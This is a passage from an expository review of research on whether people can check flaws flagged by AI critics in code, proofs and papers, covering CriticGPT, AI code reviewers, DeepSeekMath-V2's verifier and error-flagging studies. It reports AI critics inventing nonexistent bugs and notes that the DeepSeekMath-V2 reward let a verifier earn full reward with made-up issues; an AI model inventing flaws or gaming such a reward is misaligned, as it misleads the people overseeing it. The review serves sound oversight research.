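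No other group appears to have published a replication of the experiments with people. A related study of confirmation bias, by Recchia and colleagues, had a less favourable result. It gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and let them talk to a language model before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it only 69%. Others first read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone. The extended version of the study reports that reading both arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

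Recchia and colleagues also examined transcripts from the earlier experiment in which people using a model had outscored both the model alone and people alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the correct answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages. This may be because harder questions lead to longer conversations, but there is no sign in the transcripts that questioning the model helped people catch its mistakes. On questions about long stories, which people did not have time to read in full, the number of messages made no significant difference to accuracy.

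## Code review

Running a program can often settle whether a bug is real, so experimenters have a firmer standard for code than for summaries. Programmers also deal with AI-written flags in their daily work, so the evidence comes from the field as well as from experiments.

### Finding bugs without help

People miss many bugs even in short programs. For the pilot of *A Laboratory Experiment on Using Different Financial-Incentivization Schemes in Software-Engineering Experimentation* (2022), researchers planted three bugs in each of three Java programs with small mechanical edits. Participants spent roughly 8 to 14 minutes on a program. They found 11 of a possible 27 bugs (41%) and reported 17 that did not exist, so most of their reports were false. The group was small, and no AI was involved.

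In one experiment where reviewers looked for security flaws, nobody found all the confirmed vulnerabilities, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

The share of flaws that reviewers find depends heavily on which flaws the experimenters plant. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), best known for finding that reviewers overlooked code an automated review had not flagged, used 48 issues in 12 programs. The researchers avoided bugs that make a program crash, because developers seldom submit such code for review. About 78% of the issues in the Java programs and 64% in the Python programs concerned things like duplicated code or misleading documentation, so a reviewer could find most of the issues without noticing any wrong results. The order in which reviewers see the files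 may matter too. *First Come First Served* (2022) tested this by putting two bugs in a five-file change and varying which faulty file came first and which came last. As in ordinary work, the reviewers did not know that there were any bugs.

A warning can help even if it doesn't point to a line of code. An online experiment tested 146 participants, most of them software developers. After the researchers told those who had missed a common type of vulnerability that it was there, a considerable number found it on a second look, but many still missed it.

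### How OpenAI tested CriticGPT

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to flag flaws in ChatGPT's code. Newer AI reviewers have replaced it, but in the CriticGPT study McAleese and colleagues compared people, models, and people working with models on the same tasks, which field studies rarely do.

They first needed code with known bugs. Contractors took ChatGPT answers that were mostly Python, edited each one to add a subtle bug, and wrote an explanation as if they had caught it in review. The instructions were to use only bugs that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts, although McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this. Their illustration of the process starts with a function that makes n empty lists:

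```
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changes the second line to `return [[]] * n`. The output looks the same when printed, but it now contains the same list n times. If a user makes three lists and adds a 1 to the first, the 1 appears in all three. That short test is a witness for the bug, and a reviewer who is given it can confirm the flaw in a few seconds.

The planted bugs also helped to train the critic. Contractors who knew what the bug was ranked several critiques of the same code, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. CriticGPT then learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. This partly addresses the worry that a critic trained on human approval will learn to make nonexistent flaws look real, because the contractors could easily tell whether a critique had caught the planted bug. However, they had no known answer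 against which to check the critique's other claims.

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review an answer. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they could decline tasks, which they did 4% of the time. Contractors from the same pool then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own.

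Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The paper shows this comparison in a bar chart without exact figures. Another chart, which compares versions of the two models, shows catch rates of roughly 70% to 80%.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why people caught bugs at a lower rate. The most important is that people made fewer comments when they worked without a model. They also sometimes didn't know something they needed to, such as a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to spot. The first reason suggests the gap is partly due to thoroughness. Contractors paid to list every possible problem might have caught more bugs, though they would probably have reported more false ones too.

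### Caught bugs and invented bugs

In one published example, CriticGPT's critique identified a real flaw but also included an unwarranted complaint. The task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and the critique noted that a directory with a similar name would pass the check. A reviewer can confirm this with a path such as "/safedir-old/passwords.txt", which begins with the right characters but leads outside the directory. The critique also listed as a problem that the function opened files only for reading, although the task required nothing more.

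Some comments are harder to judge. CriticGPT objected to an encryption program partly because the program imported a library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on this program was invented, but they don't specify which. A reviewer who does not know the two libraries has to look them up before judging the objection.

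The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the planted bug, and the more likely it was to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control this trade-off. It makes the model quote a passage of code and comment on it, generates several continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats. From the 28 resulting critiques it selects the one with the highest value of

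reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Raising the bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more real flaws but also report more that don't exist. The researchers tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five quoted passages, and used the one averaging four for the main version of CriticGPT. They did not know which setting would be best for producing training data, because finding out would have required collecting data and training a separate model for each.

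To test people working with CriticGPT, the researchers filled in the review form with its comments before the contractor began. Contractors could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added new ones.

Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. They invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone but more than people alone, so they must have removed some of the problems CriticGPT had invented and left others in. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that invented bugs sometimes led trainers to make mistakes in their ratings.

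The contractors seem to have kept a larger share of the critic's true comments than of its false ones. On natural bugs, the teams achieved a better combination of thoroughness and accuracy than the critic did at any length setting. If contractors had deleted comments without regard to whether they were true, they would have lost real bugs along with the invented ones. The two shares are unknown, because McAleese and colleagues report how often contractors deleted comments but not how many of the deleted comments were true.

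Raters' overall preferences show less benefit from the human checkers. On natural bugs, raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's own critiques 62.8% of the time. The two figures are within each other's margin of error, so there is no sign that raters liked the critiques more when a person was added. OpenAI's announcement describes the first result as people with CriticGPT outperforming people without it 60% of the time, but the figure measures how often raters preferred the teams' critiques.

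Preferences are a doubtful guide to whether a comment is correct. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models*, Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025) took 280 review requests from an online forum and had four judges rank a comment by ChatGPT (the older GPT-3.5) against the three human comments with the most votes. The judges ranked ChatGPT's comments higher, even above the answers that the people requesting review had accepted. The researchers told the judges to ignore style but could not rule out that polished grammar influenced the rankings.

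### Answers already rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check, contractors re-rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique and gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

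The two groups of answers were different, so the comparison does not show that critiques made people four times as good at noticing problems. The first group contained only answers in which the critic had claimed a problem. Suppose that 100 answers were rated flawless, that contractors re-rating them without critiques would mark down six, and that the critic claims a problem in 25, including all six. Contractors who reviewed only those 25, still without critiques, would mark down the same six, which is also 24%. In this invented case the critic helps by picking out the bad answers, but reading its critiques does not improve anyone's judgement.

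Both effects probably contributed. Separating them would have required a second group of contractors to judge the selected answers without the critiques. The 24% may also include answers that contractors marked down because they believed a false critique, since they had only their own judgement to tell whether the problem was real.

### Noisy ratings and a failed test

The contractors agreed most about whether a critique had caught a bug described on the form. They agreed less about whether a critique contained an invented problem or a trivial complaint. When choosing the better of two critiques, they often disagreed if the form didn't describe a known bug, but agreed much more often if the code had a planted one.

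To recognise a described bug in a critique, a contractor mostly has to compare two pieces of text. To decide whether an unfamiliar claim is true, the contractor has to understand the code, and the lower agreement shows that people often reach different verdicts. McAleese and colleagues suspect that such inconsistent ratings are also why the critics they trained without planted bugs did much worse.

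In another of their experiments, which didn't use ratings, contractors tried to pick the correct one of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem. One solution had passed the official tests and the other had failed. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Some pairs came with a critique of each solution. The critiques made no significant difference, and accuracy fell steeply on harder problems.

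This is a negative result on whether flags help people tell good work from bad, the question that matters most for supervision. Saunders and colleagues also found no clear benefit when they asked people to choose between answers. But the test on contest problems used an early critic and only one critique per solution. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that one attempt at a critique was not enough to find the bugs. If so, the critic failed to find the bugs, and the test shows little about how well people would have checked a correct flag.

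They also trained models to judge whether code contained a planted bug, without saying where. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model's verdict that a program is sound is therefore weak evidence that a critic would find no real flaws.

### Warnings from static-analysis tools

Programmers were checking automated warnings long before language models could write them. A static-analysis tool scans code without running it and reports patterns that often indicate a bug. Many of its warnings are false or unimportant. *Understanding Static Code Warnings* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research that put the share of warnings not worth acting on between 35% and 91%. At the upper end, a developer has to reject more than nine warnings in ten.

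*Static Code Analysis to Detect Software Security Vulnerabilities* (Baca and colleagues, 2009) reports an industry experiment, using real vulnerabilities, on whether developers could recognise which warnings from a leading static-analysis tool of the time pointed to a security threat. The average developer could not, and only developers with particular kinds of experience did better than chance. Experience with static-analysis tools more than doubled the number of correct answers, and experience with both the tools and security almost tripled it.

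A developer who checks warnings at chance level adds nothing, because if 10% of a tool's warnings are real, about 10% of the ones the developer accepts will be real too. The tool had already located the suspected flaw in the code, but people who did not know how that type of vulnerability worked still could not reliably tell whether the warning was real. Expertise seems to matter as much for checking these warnings as one would expect it to for finding the flaws.

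The result is old, and the tools of 2009 did not write explanations tailored to the program or answer questions. Better messages seem to help somewhat. Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues (2021) asked developers to correct code, showing some of them security notifications from SpotBugs or SonarQube, two widely used tools. Of the developers who saw no notification, 96% got at least one correction wrong, compared with 86% of those who saw SonarQube's and 67% of those who saw SpotBugs's. Participants particularly liked the examples of vulnerable code and of solutions. But these error rates do not measure checking accuracy, because correcting code is a different task from rejecting a false warning, and a person may accept a true warning and still write a bad fix.

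### The reviewers that replaced CriticGPT

CriticGPT reviewed one short answer at a time. It could not search other files, and its developers had not tested it on bugs spread across many parts of a program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe its successor at OpenAI in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They write that CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. The newer reviewer, trained as part of the GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models, can search the whole code base and run code. In their tests, a GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when given these two abilities, and special training improved it further.

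For code reviews that people read, OpenAI accepted that its model would miss somewhat more bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because it expected programmers to stop using a reviewer that raised too many. For automatic checks during training, it prefers to catch more bugs and accept more false alarms, since no person has to read them.

By October 2025 this reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. A pull request is a set of code changes that an author submits for review before adding it to a project. Other widely used coding agents that review pull requests include Cursor, Devin, GitHub's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude.

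Trębacz and colleagues also tested how well their reviewer finds known issues with less computing power per review. Even with a small fraction of the computing power used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious issues that authors had previously confirmed. They take this as evidence that verification can take less computing power than generation, but here a model did both. The result covers only the computing power needed to find flaws that people had already confirmed. The test could not show whether any new issues the reviewer raised were real.

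### How developers respond to AI comments

Public code repositories record what happened after each review comment, so researchers can study responses on a large scale. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,326 comments from AI review tools on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They analysed 4,486 of these, along with 1,166 comments by human reviewers in the same projects. They used one language model to identify comments that contained a specific suggestion, and another to check whether later edits carried out at least part of it. In a test sample, the models agreed with human labels about 91% of the time on whether a comment had led to such a change.

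*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects. It counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its thread as resolved on GitHub. Trębacz and colleagues report a third measure, how often authors at OpenAI changed their code in response to a comment.

| AI reviewer | What counted as a response | Share of comments |
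|---|---|---|
| Two tools that comment on whole files | Later edits carried out the suggestion | 0.9% and 4.2% |
| Two tools that comment on specific lines | Later edits carried out the suggestion | 6.5% and 19.2% |
| Codex reviewer inside OpenAI | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Codex on GitHub | Someone marked the thread resolved | 54.8% |
| Cursor on GitHub | Someone marked the thread resolved | 67.2% |
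| Copilot on GitHub | Someone marked the thread resolved | 72.9% |

The share was 60% for the human comments that Sun and colleagues analysed. The higher figures further down the table are partly due to better tools. The tools that Sun and colleagues studied mostly ran on older models, and 40% of the comments from the most popular one contained no specific suggestion. But the definitions also differ, and closing a thread takes only one click and no change to the code.

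None of these figures is the share of comments that were right. With π again standing for the share that are true, and s and f now for the shares of true and false comments that authors act on,

share acted on = πs + (1 − π)f

The percentage of comments that authors act on is not enough to work out how many comments are true, or how often authors act on true comments and on false ones. If 60% of comments are true, authors who check very well, acting on 90% of the true comments and none of the false ones, act on 54% of all comments. Authors who don't check at all and act on slightly more than half of the comments at random can produce the same figure, which is close to the Codex reviewer's.

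Code authors have reasons to act on a false comment. Making a harmless change can take less time than arguing. A human reviewer can also often hold up a pull request until the author responds, which may be one reason human comments lead to more changes. An AI agent may make the decision instead of the author. At OpenAI, authors often used Codex itself to make the change. In the GitHub data, Cynthia and colleagues excluded about 1,600 comments from part of their analysis because an AI agent had resolved them.

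Pull request authors also leave true comments unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which the pull request's author replied to an unresolved comment. In 114 of them, the author accepted the comment but did not close the thread. In another 25, the author postponed the suggestion. The author rejected the comment as incorrect in 67 cases, and in 12 more replied that the code already dealt with the problem. In one of these 12, the check the agent called for was four lines above.

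The most common reason for rejecting a comment (112 cases) was that the author had written the code that way on purpose. Such a comment can describe the code correctly and still be a false flag, because the project doesn't consider the behaviour a flaw. Rejecting it requires knowing the project's intentions, which may not appear in the code. Experienced contributors gave this reason in 29% of their discussions and less experienced ones in 17%. The less experienced contributors may have had fewer such cases or not known enough to recognise them.

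These discussions are a small and unusual sample, since only 655 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had a reply from the author. The others may have been false, too minor to address, or never read. Nobody checked the 39,061 resolved comments for mistakes. A better estimate would come from randomly sampling both resolved and unresolved comments and checking whether each was true, using engineers who know the project or tests that show the bug.

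The best predictor of a useful comment, by the researchers' definition, was whether it included replacement code that the author could apply directly. People acted on 75.5% of comments with such code and 64.6% of those without. A concrete fix may make a claim easier to check because it shows exactly what the agent flagged as wrong. It also makes the claim easier to accept without checking. The data do not distinguish between these two explanations. Even together, the measured features predicted which comments people would act on only slightly better than chance.

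Developers mostly favour AI review but have doubts about its reliability. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar reviewed one pull request with an AI assessment shown at the start and another with an assistant that only answered questions. Most preferred to see the assessment first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, but they worried about false alarms and how far to trust the tool. The study did not measure whether they correctly judged the problems the AI flagged.

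*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey from summer 2026, with responses from 2,590 developers at a multinational software company. Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards broader questions such as design and intent. Some developers said in interviews that they could do this because they trusted AI review to clear up many of the defects, while others worried about relying on it too much. Developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code than those who did not.

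## Proofs and research papers

A reviewer can test a claimed bug by running the program, but has to read a proof written in ordinary language to check a claimed flaw in it. Most of the evidence on how well people check proofs comes from research on teaching and predates AI critics.

### How well people judge short proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates who were taking a first course in writing proofs. Each student read four short arguments for the same true statement, that if the square of a positive whole number n is divisible by 3, then so is n. Earlier students had written the arguments, only one of which was a proof. On a first reading, 46% of the judgements were correct and 25% were wrong. In the rest, the student was unsure.

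One of the failed arguments starts with a number n whose square is a multiple of 3. In the second sentence, n is written as 3m, where m is a whole number, and the rest is the calculation n² = 9m² = 3(3m²). But writing n as 3m assumes that n is a multiple of 3, which the argument was supposed to prove. Only two of the eight students rejected the argument at first, and four called it a proof. A student who is told that the second sentence assumes the conclusion only has to compare that sentence with the theorem to check this.

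After rereading the arguments and discussing them with the interviewer, the students got 81% of the judgements right, and seven of the eight rejected the argument about 3m. One of the seven had first accepted it, then rejected it because of its last line. She looked back and noticed that the argument started in the wrong place only after the interviewer asked where the m had come from. The question worked much like a flag, leading her to the faulty step without saying what was wrong there. It is unclear how much such questions helped, because by the end the students had also had more time, had seen all four arguments, and could no longer answer "unsure".

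Mathematicians judge proofs better than undergraduates do, but they don't always agree with each other. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock showed six short arguments to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 mathematicians and recorded their eye movements. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes, but the undergraduates did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took. The undergraduates spent 55% of their time looking at formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, who gave more attention to the words that express most of the logic.

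The mathematicians disagreed about the other three arguments, including the one that Selden and Selden consider a proof, and they split six to six on one of them. In an earlier study by Weber (2008), eight mathematicians judged Selden and Selden's four arguments and were unanimous on only two. Some of the objections that Inglis and Alcock recorded were about style, and others were about how much a proof may leave out. One mathematician complained that an argument about the number e relied on a lot of unstated calculus, but thought it was probably valid.

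Inglis and Alcock could not tell whether some mathematicians had overlooked problems or had different standards for what a proof must spell out. If standards differ, experts would disagree about whether some claimed flaws are real. They should be able to agree on whether a sentence assumes the conclusion, but may not agree on whether a step needs more justification.

### Planted errors in research papers

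Referees of research papers have to follow much longer arguments. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended accepting the flawed papers. Referees also have to consider whether a paper is new and important, and other research it cites suggests that people judge each aspect less well when they judge several at once. Similarly, in a test on 13 papers with deliberate errors, GPT-4 struggled to spot the errors when researchers asked for a general review, but did better when they asked specifically for errors.

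Xi and colleagues then ran a larger test. They used language models to produce 713 altered versions of machine-learning papers, each with an inserted error that undermined one of the paper's main claims. They asked five leading models of 2025 to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, with the error among its first three passages in 19.2% of the altered versions and among its first ten in 39.1%.

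In about 61% of cases, therefore, a person could check ten passages suggested by GPT-5 without reaching the planted error. Newer models may well do better. Xi and colleagues did not have experts search the same papers, so the test doesn't show whether people would have found more.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's second check

Some developers use the distinction between finding flaws and checking claimed flaws when they train models. One example is DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in November 2025. It writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and looks for problems in them.

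Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier. Given a problem and a proof, the verifier lists the issues it finds and then scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward in training was

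1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

This formula does not account for the listed issues. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier can miss the real error, invent another, give the proof 0 and receive the full reward.

Models often reach the right verdict on a proof for the wrong reason. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 888 expert-annotated proofs. On average, the share of invalid proofs that models correctly rejected was 12.3 percentage points lower when their explanations also had to agree with the experts'. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, the share fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. These proofs were harder to judge than usual because Kong and colleagues had selected ones on which a model gave inconsistent verdicts.

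Shao and colleagues addressed the problem with a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's written analyses on whether the issues existed and whether they justified the score. A second model learned to give the same ratings. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating, so a correct score backed by invented issues received little reward.

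The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the second model gave these ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. The increase is good evidence of fewer invented issues only if the second model can reliably recognise them.

In later rounds of training, the two checks also replaced human labelling:

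1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. If an analysis reports issues, the second check assesses it several times, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the same lowest score, it receives that score.
4. If no analysis contains a valid issue, the proof receives 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

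Shao and colleagues justify this partly by saying that reviewing the issues a verifier has listed is easier than finding issues from scratch, and that models need fewer examples to learn it. They say they noticed this while experts were labelling proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses. They did not run a controlled comparison with some experts searching the same proofs without the analyses, so there are no times or error rates for the two tasks.

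The finished system was very good at proofs, solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That doesn't show whether checking claimed flaws was easier than finding them, because a second opinion can filter out invented issues even when it is just as hard to form as the first.

### Judging one proposed error at a time

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test with models. A model acts first as a critic and then as a checker. The critic lists possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half, and then in each quarter if the text is worth dividing that far. It can see the full solution throughout.

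The checker receives the problem, the full solution and one of the proposed errors. It decides whether the error is nonexistent, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The researchers repeat this 16 times, and the share of "serious" verdicts is the error's score. If any proposed error scores above a chosen threshold, the method rejects the solution.

They compared this with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and the score is the share of verdicts that reject it. Both methods produce a score, so their results depend on the threshold. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common way to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots s, the share of true flags that a checker accepts, against f, the share of false flags it accepts, as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly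 chosen true flag scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three true flags receive 15, 12 and 6 votes, and two false flags receive 8 and 1. There are six ways to pair a true flag with a false one, and the true flag has more votes in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Nie and colleagues had a model judge 94 solutions to 20 research-level mathematics problems; 35 solutions were valid and 59 invalid. They deliberately chose a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate a verifier facing problems it cannot reliably solve. When the model judged whole solutions, its AUROC for telling invalid solutions from valid ones was 0.68. When it judged specific proposed errors, its AUROC for telling serious errors from minor or unreal ones was 0.90. Each score came from 15 verdicts by the same model.

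The AUROC of 0.90 for checking covers only errors that the critic proposed. An invalid solution whose real error the critic missed can lower the model's score for judging whole solutions, but not its score for checking. Some of the critic's false proposals may also have been easy to dismiss. The labels for checking are also less certain, because people decided which solutions were valid, but another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were serious. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the AUROC for checking is too high.

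A test of the complete method avoids these problems, because it scores only whether the method rejects invalid solutions and accepts valid ones. The researchers allowed each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, since valid solutions to hard problems are rare and wrongly rejecting one is a serious loss. The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions that each method rejected under this limit. All methods used gpt-oss-120b. The last column is for a checker with extra training on proposed errors.

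| Solutions | Voting | Separate checking | Separate checking, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, a university competition | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify, competition problems | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Research-level problems | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

On the research-level problems, voting rejected about 21 of the 59 invalid solutions and separate checking rejected about 34, which would leave experts with 25 invalid solutions to read instead of 38. Increasing the votes from 16 to 64 did not improve voting. On Hard2Verify, training the checker did not help because the critic had not proposed a serious error in most of the remaining invalid solutions.

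These percentages are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same solutions on which they measured the results. With only 35 valid research-level solutions, the 5% limit allows a method to reject at most one of them. In another test, on the Putnam problems, they set the thresholds using 100 other valid solutions. Separate checking then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected nothing, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions used to set its threshold had all 16 votes against them.

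The advantage does not seem to come from checks taking much less work than searches. On Hard2Verify, the model wrote about 1,900 tokens (words or parts of words) to search one part of a solution and, by the researchers' estimate, about 1,400 to check one proposed error once. Each solution needed about six searches and had only about three proposed errors to check, but each error was checked 16 times. Separate checking still did better than voting when both could use the same number of tokens.

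The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model judges a solution more accurately when it searches for specific errors and then checks each one. It does not measure how much easier it is to check a claimed error than to find one, because Nie and colleagues compare checking with judging whole solutions and do not report a finding rate for individual errors. People also did none of the checking in these tests.

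### Errors that experts confirmed

Nie and colleagues applied the method, using stronger models, to 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after correction. The method also found a mistake in an earlier version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed it.

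These cases show that experts can recognise correctly flagged errors in very advanced mathematics, even ones that earlier readers overlooked. But the reported result covers only confirmed mistakes and omits the number of proposed errors that the experts rejected, so precision cannot be calculated from it.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports claimed flaws that were rejected as well as those that were confirmed. The researchers used GPT-5 to flag objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or numbers that contradict each other, in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. A second GPT-5 model reviewed each flag and removed those it considered false. The researchers then drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag and checked all 316 flags in them. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%.

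Some of the confirmed flags were quick to check. One paper stated that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices (a type common in statistics) is always positive semidefinite, which is a known mistake in linear algebra. Another paper said that a procedure ran for 500 steps in the text but 1,000 in a table. Other flags took more work to check. GPT-5 correctly objected to one step in a proof that a certain method always gives different graphs different representations. The human reviewer went further and constructed two different graphs with the same representation, which showed that the theorem itself was false.

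Many false flags came from errors in converting the papers to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and GPT-5 reported the resulting formula as wrong. In another, the conversion misread the indentation in an algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong condition. According to Bianchi and colleagues, a person could usually recognise these errors fairly easily from GPT-5's explanation. Unusual notation caused other false flags. One paper used Z for a vector of probabilities and defined it clearly, but GPT-5 objected, probably because Z usually stands for something else.

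Most of the confirmed mistakes were small. The reviewers considered 86 of them substantive, meaning that they could affect a result or its interpretation, or seriously confuse a reader. Thus 27% of the 316 flags identified a substantive mistake. GPT-5 marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the reviewers agreed on 62 of these. The reviewers also disagreed with each other about which mistakes were substantive.

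### What confirmation leaves open

Reviewers accepted 83.2% of the flags. This equals precision only if they judged every flag correctly, and Bianchi and colleagues had no independent labels to check this. If the reviewers were always right, 263 flags were true and 53 were false. But they would also have accepted 263 flags if 210 were true and 106 were false, and they accepted all of the true ones and half of the false ones. Precision would then be 66%.

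The reviewers rejected 53 flags and judged 50 of the 207 corrections that GPT-5 proposed for confirmed mistakes to be wrong or inadequate. They were also specialists checking mistakes that usually have a definite answer, so an error rate as high as in the invented example is unlikely. But they were the study's own authors, and a model had already removed the flags it identified as false, so the remaining flags may have been unusually hard to reject. The 83.2% also does not apply to a critic whose flags are unfiltered.

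Neither group of researchers had experts search the same papers without seeing the flags. Nie and colleagues suggest that finding the mistakes in the 11 preprints might have taken experts substantial effort. That is plausible, but an unaided search could have found the same mistakes, or more serious ones that the method missed. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written, and their system found 60% of the errors. That rate measures the model's performance, so it doesn't show how much easier it is for people to check claimed errors than to find them.

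Another test uses mistakes that authors later correct themselves. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors had disclosed. As with planted flaws, a paper may also contain errors that nobody has recorded, so the researchers treat their count of false flags as an upper limit.

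### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof can remove the need for a person to judge each step. Its author writes it in a language such as Lean, where every statement has one exact meaning. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. If the kernel accepts a step, a critic who calls the step invalid is wrong, unless the kernel has a bug.

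Barkallah and colleagues wrote in 2026 that translating research mathematics into such a language could take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. They propose a compromise in which a model rewrites an ordinary proof as short blocks, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and then checks the blocks separately. A model still does the checking, so this does not offer the certainty of a formal proof.

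In August 2026, OpenAI released formal Lean proofs of ten new results in mathematics and computer science. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) measured how much of this material people still had to read. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, and the statements of what they proved took up 55.6 kilobytes, about 0.3% as much. Lean's kernel can check the proofs, but a person has to decide whether each formal statement means the same as the original mathematical question.

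The statements are short but difficult to assess, because they use 218 definitions written for this release rather than the standard ones in Lean's mathematical library. A reader has to check that each one matches what mathematicians normally mean by the term. If any definition is too narrow or too broad, the kernel may have correctly checked a proof of the wrong theorem.

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely equal balls can fill space, shows how small such a difference can be. It proves that the density within a sphere of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where c is a constant. According to Kallel and El Louadi, a critic pointed out in 2017 that the formal statement allows a different c for each arrangement of balls, whereas the intended statement required a single c for all of them. A reader can confirm this difference just by looking at where the statement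 introduces c, but noticing it without help requires comparing the whole formal statement with the intended one.

One of OpenAI's ten results, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about infinite groups, was still in dispute in late August. A critique claimed that the groups in the counterexample did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rejected the claim, and others reported an apparent error in the critique. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already confirmed that the groups in the formal proof meet it, and the objection could apply only to the written argument.

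Other definitions in the same statement still need an expert's judgement. One defines property (T), a condition on how a group can act on certain infinite-dimensional spaces. OpenAI's definition considers only spaces at the same level of Lean's hierarchy of types as the group itself. Kallel and El Louadi don't claim this is a mistake. To decide whether the restriction matters, a checker has to know both the mathematics and Lean, and few people do.

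## Fact-checking

To check a claim that a statement is false, a person usually has to find a source, decide whether to trust it, and compare it with the statement. A source is weaker evidence than a failing test because it can be wrong or out of date, or use a word in a different sense from the statement.

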